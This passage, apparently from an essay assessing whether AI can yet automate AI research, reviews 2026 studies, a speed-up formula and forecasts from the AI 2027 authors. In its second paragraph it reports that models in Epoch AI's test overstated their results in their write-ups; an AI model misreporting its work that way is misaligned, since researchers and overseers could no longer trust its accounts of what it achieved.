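Models have probably gained one of the abilities that Tomás B. thought the threshold required, an understanding of code in the ordinary sense of "understand". In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

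Epoch AI (October 2026) tested something closer to scientific intuition in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Human researchers had recently invented a better training method, and Epoch asked two models that had never seen it to invent one as good. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

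This is the clearest evidence that an ingredient was still missing, though it concerns only one research problem, and the models might do better on others. Two newer models did better on the task without fully solving it, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether models can invent such methods.

One likely reason that models that can settle famous mathematical problems do so badly here is that ideas about training are harder to test than proofs. A proof can be checked step by step, so a model can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. Testing an idea about training requires an expensive experiment, and the results of a small one may not hold at full size. Researchers therefore need a feel for which ideas are worth the money. That seems close to what Tomás B. meant by scientific intuition, and progress in mathematics turned out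 to be a poor guide to whether models have it.

Models have made more progress on common sense. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When the models had to be right every time, across repeated tries and small changes to the question, the average fell to 86%. Most of the mistakes were in visual perception, which matters less for writing training code than for physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher. The inconsistency matters more, because an agent that runs experiments for days has many chances to make a simple mistake.

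### How near the threshold is

A model that is a good engineer and a poor scientist can still speed up research, but only to a point. Let *f* be the share of research time that goes on engineering, and suppose that AI makes this part *s* times faster. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If, to use invented figures, engineering takes 80% of research time and AI makes it ten times faster, research goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if engineering were instant, research would go only five times faster, because people would still do the other 20% at their old speed. A laboratory could therefore benefit greatly from AI without reaching the self-sustaining improvement Tomás B. described.

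Some forecasters now expect the remaining part to fall soon. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that, even the author with the earliest forecast had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

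AI that could replace the best researchers would meet any reasonable reading of Tomás B.'s threshold. If it arrives in 2027, about five years after his comment, "no longer seems very far away" will look like a good description, especially compared with the forecasts of 2040 or later that were common in 2022. If 2027 passes without it and the forecast date moves later again, the description will look worse. Tomás B.'s only comment on *AI 2027* among the quick takes was to laugh at how important the president is in it, and he didn't discuss the date.

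The forecast's main support is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. That is more direct evidence than anyone had in 2022, when Tomás B. had to argue from test scores and spending. But it comes from one laboratory, and the formula above would also give a speed-up of a few times for AI that was excellent at engineering but lacked much scientific judgement. Epoch's results fit that reading, although Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the models it tested. A better test would hide another new human method from the latest models and measure how much of its gain they can achieve without it.
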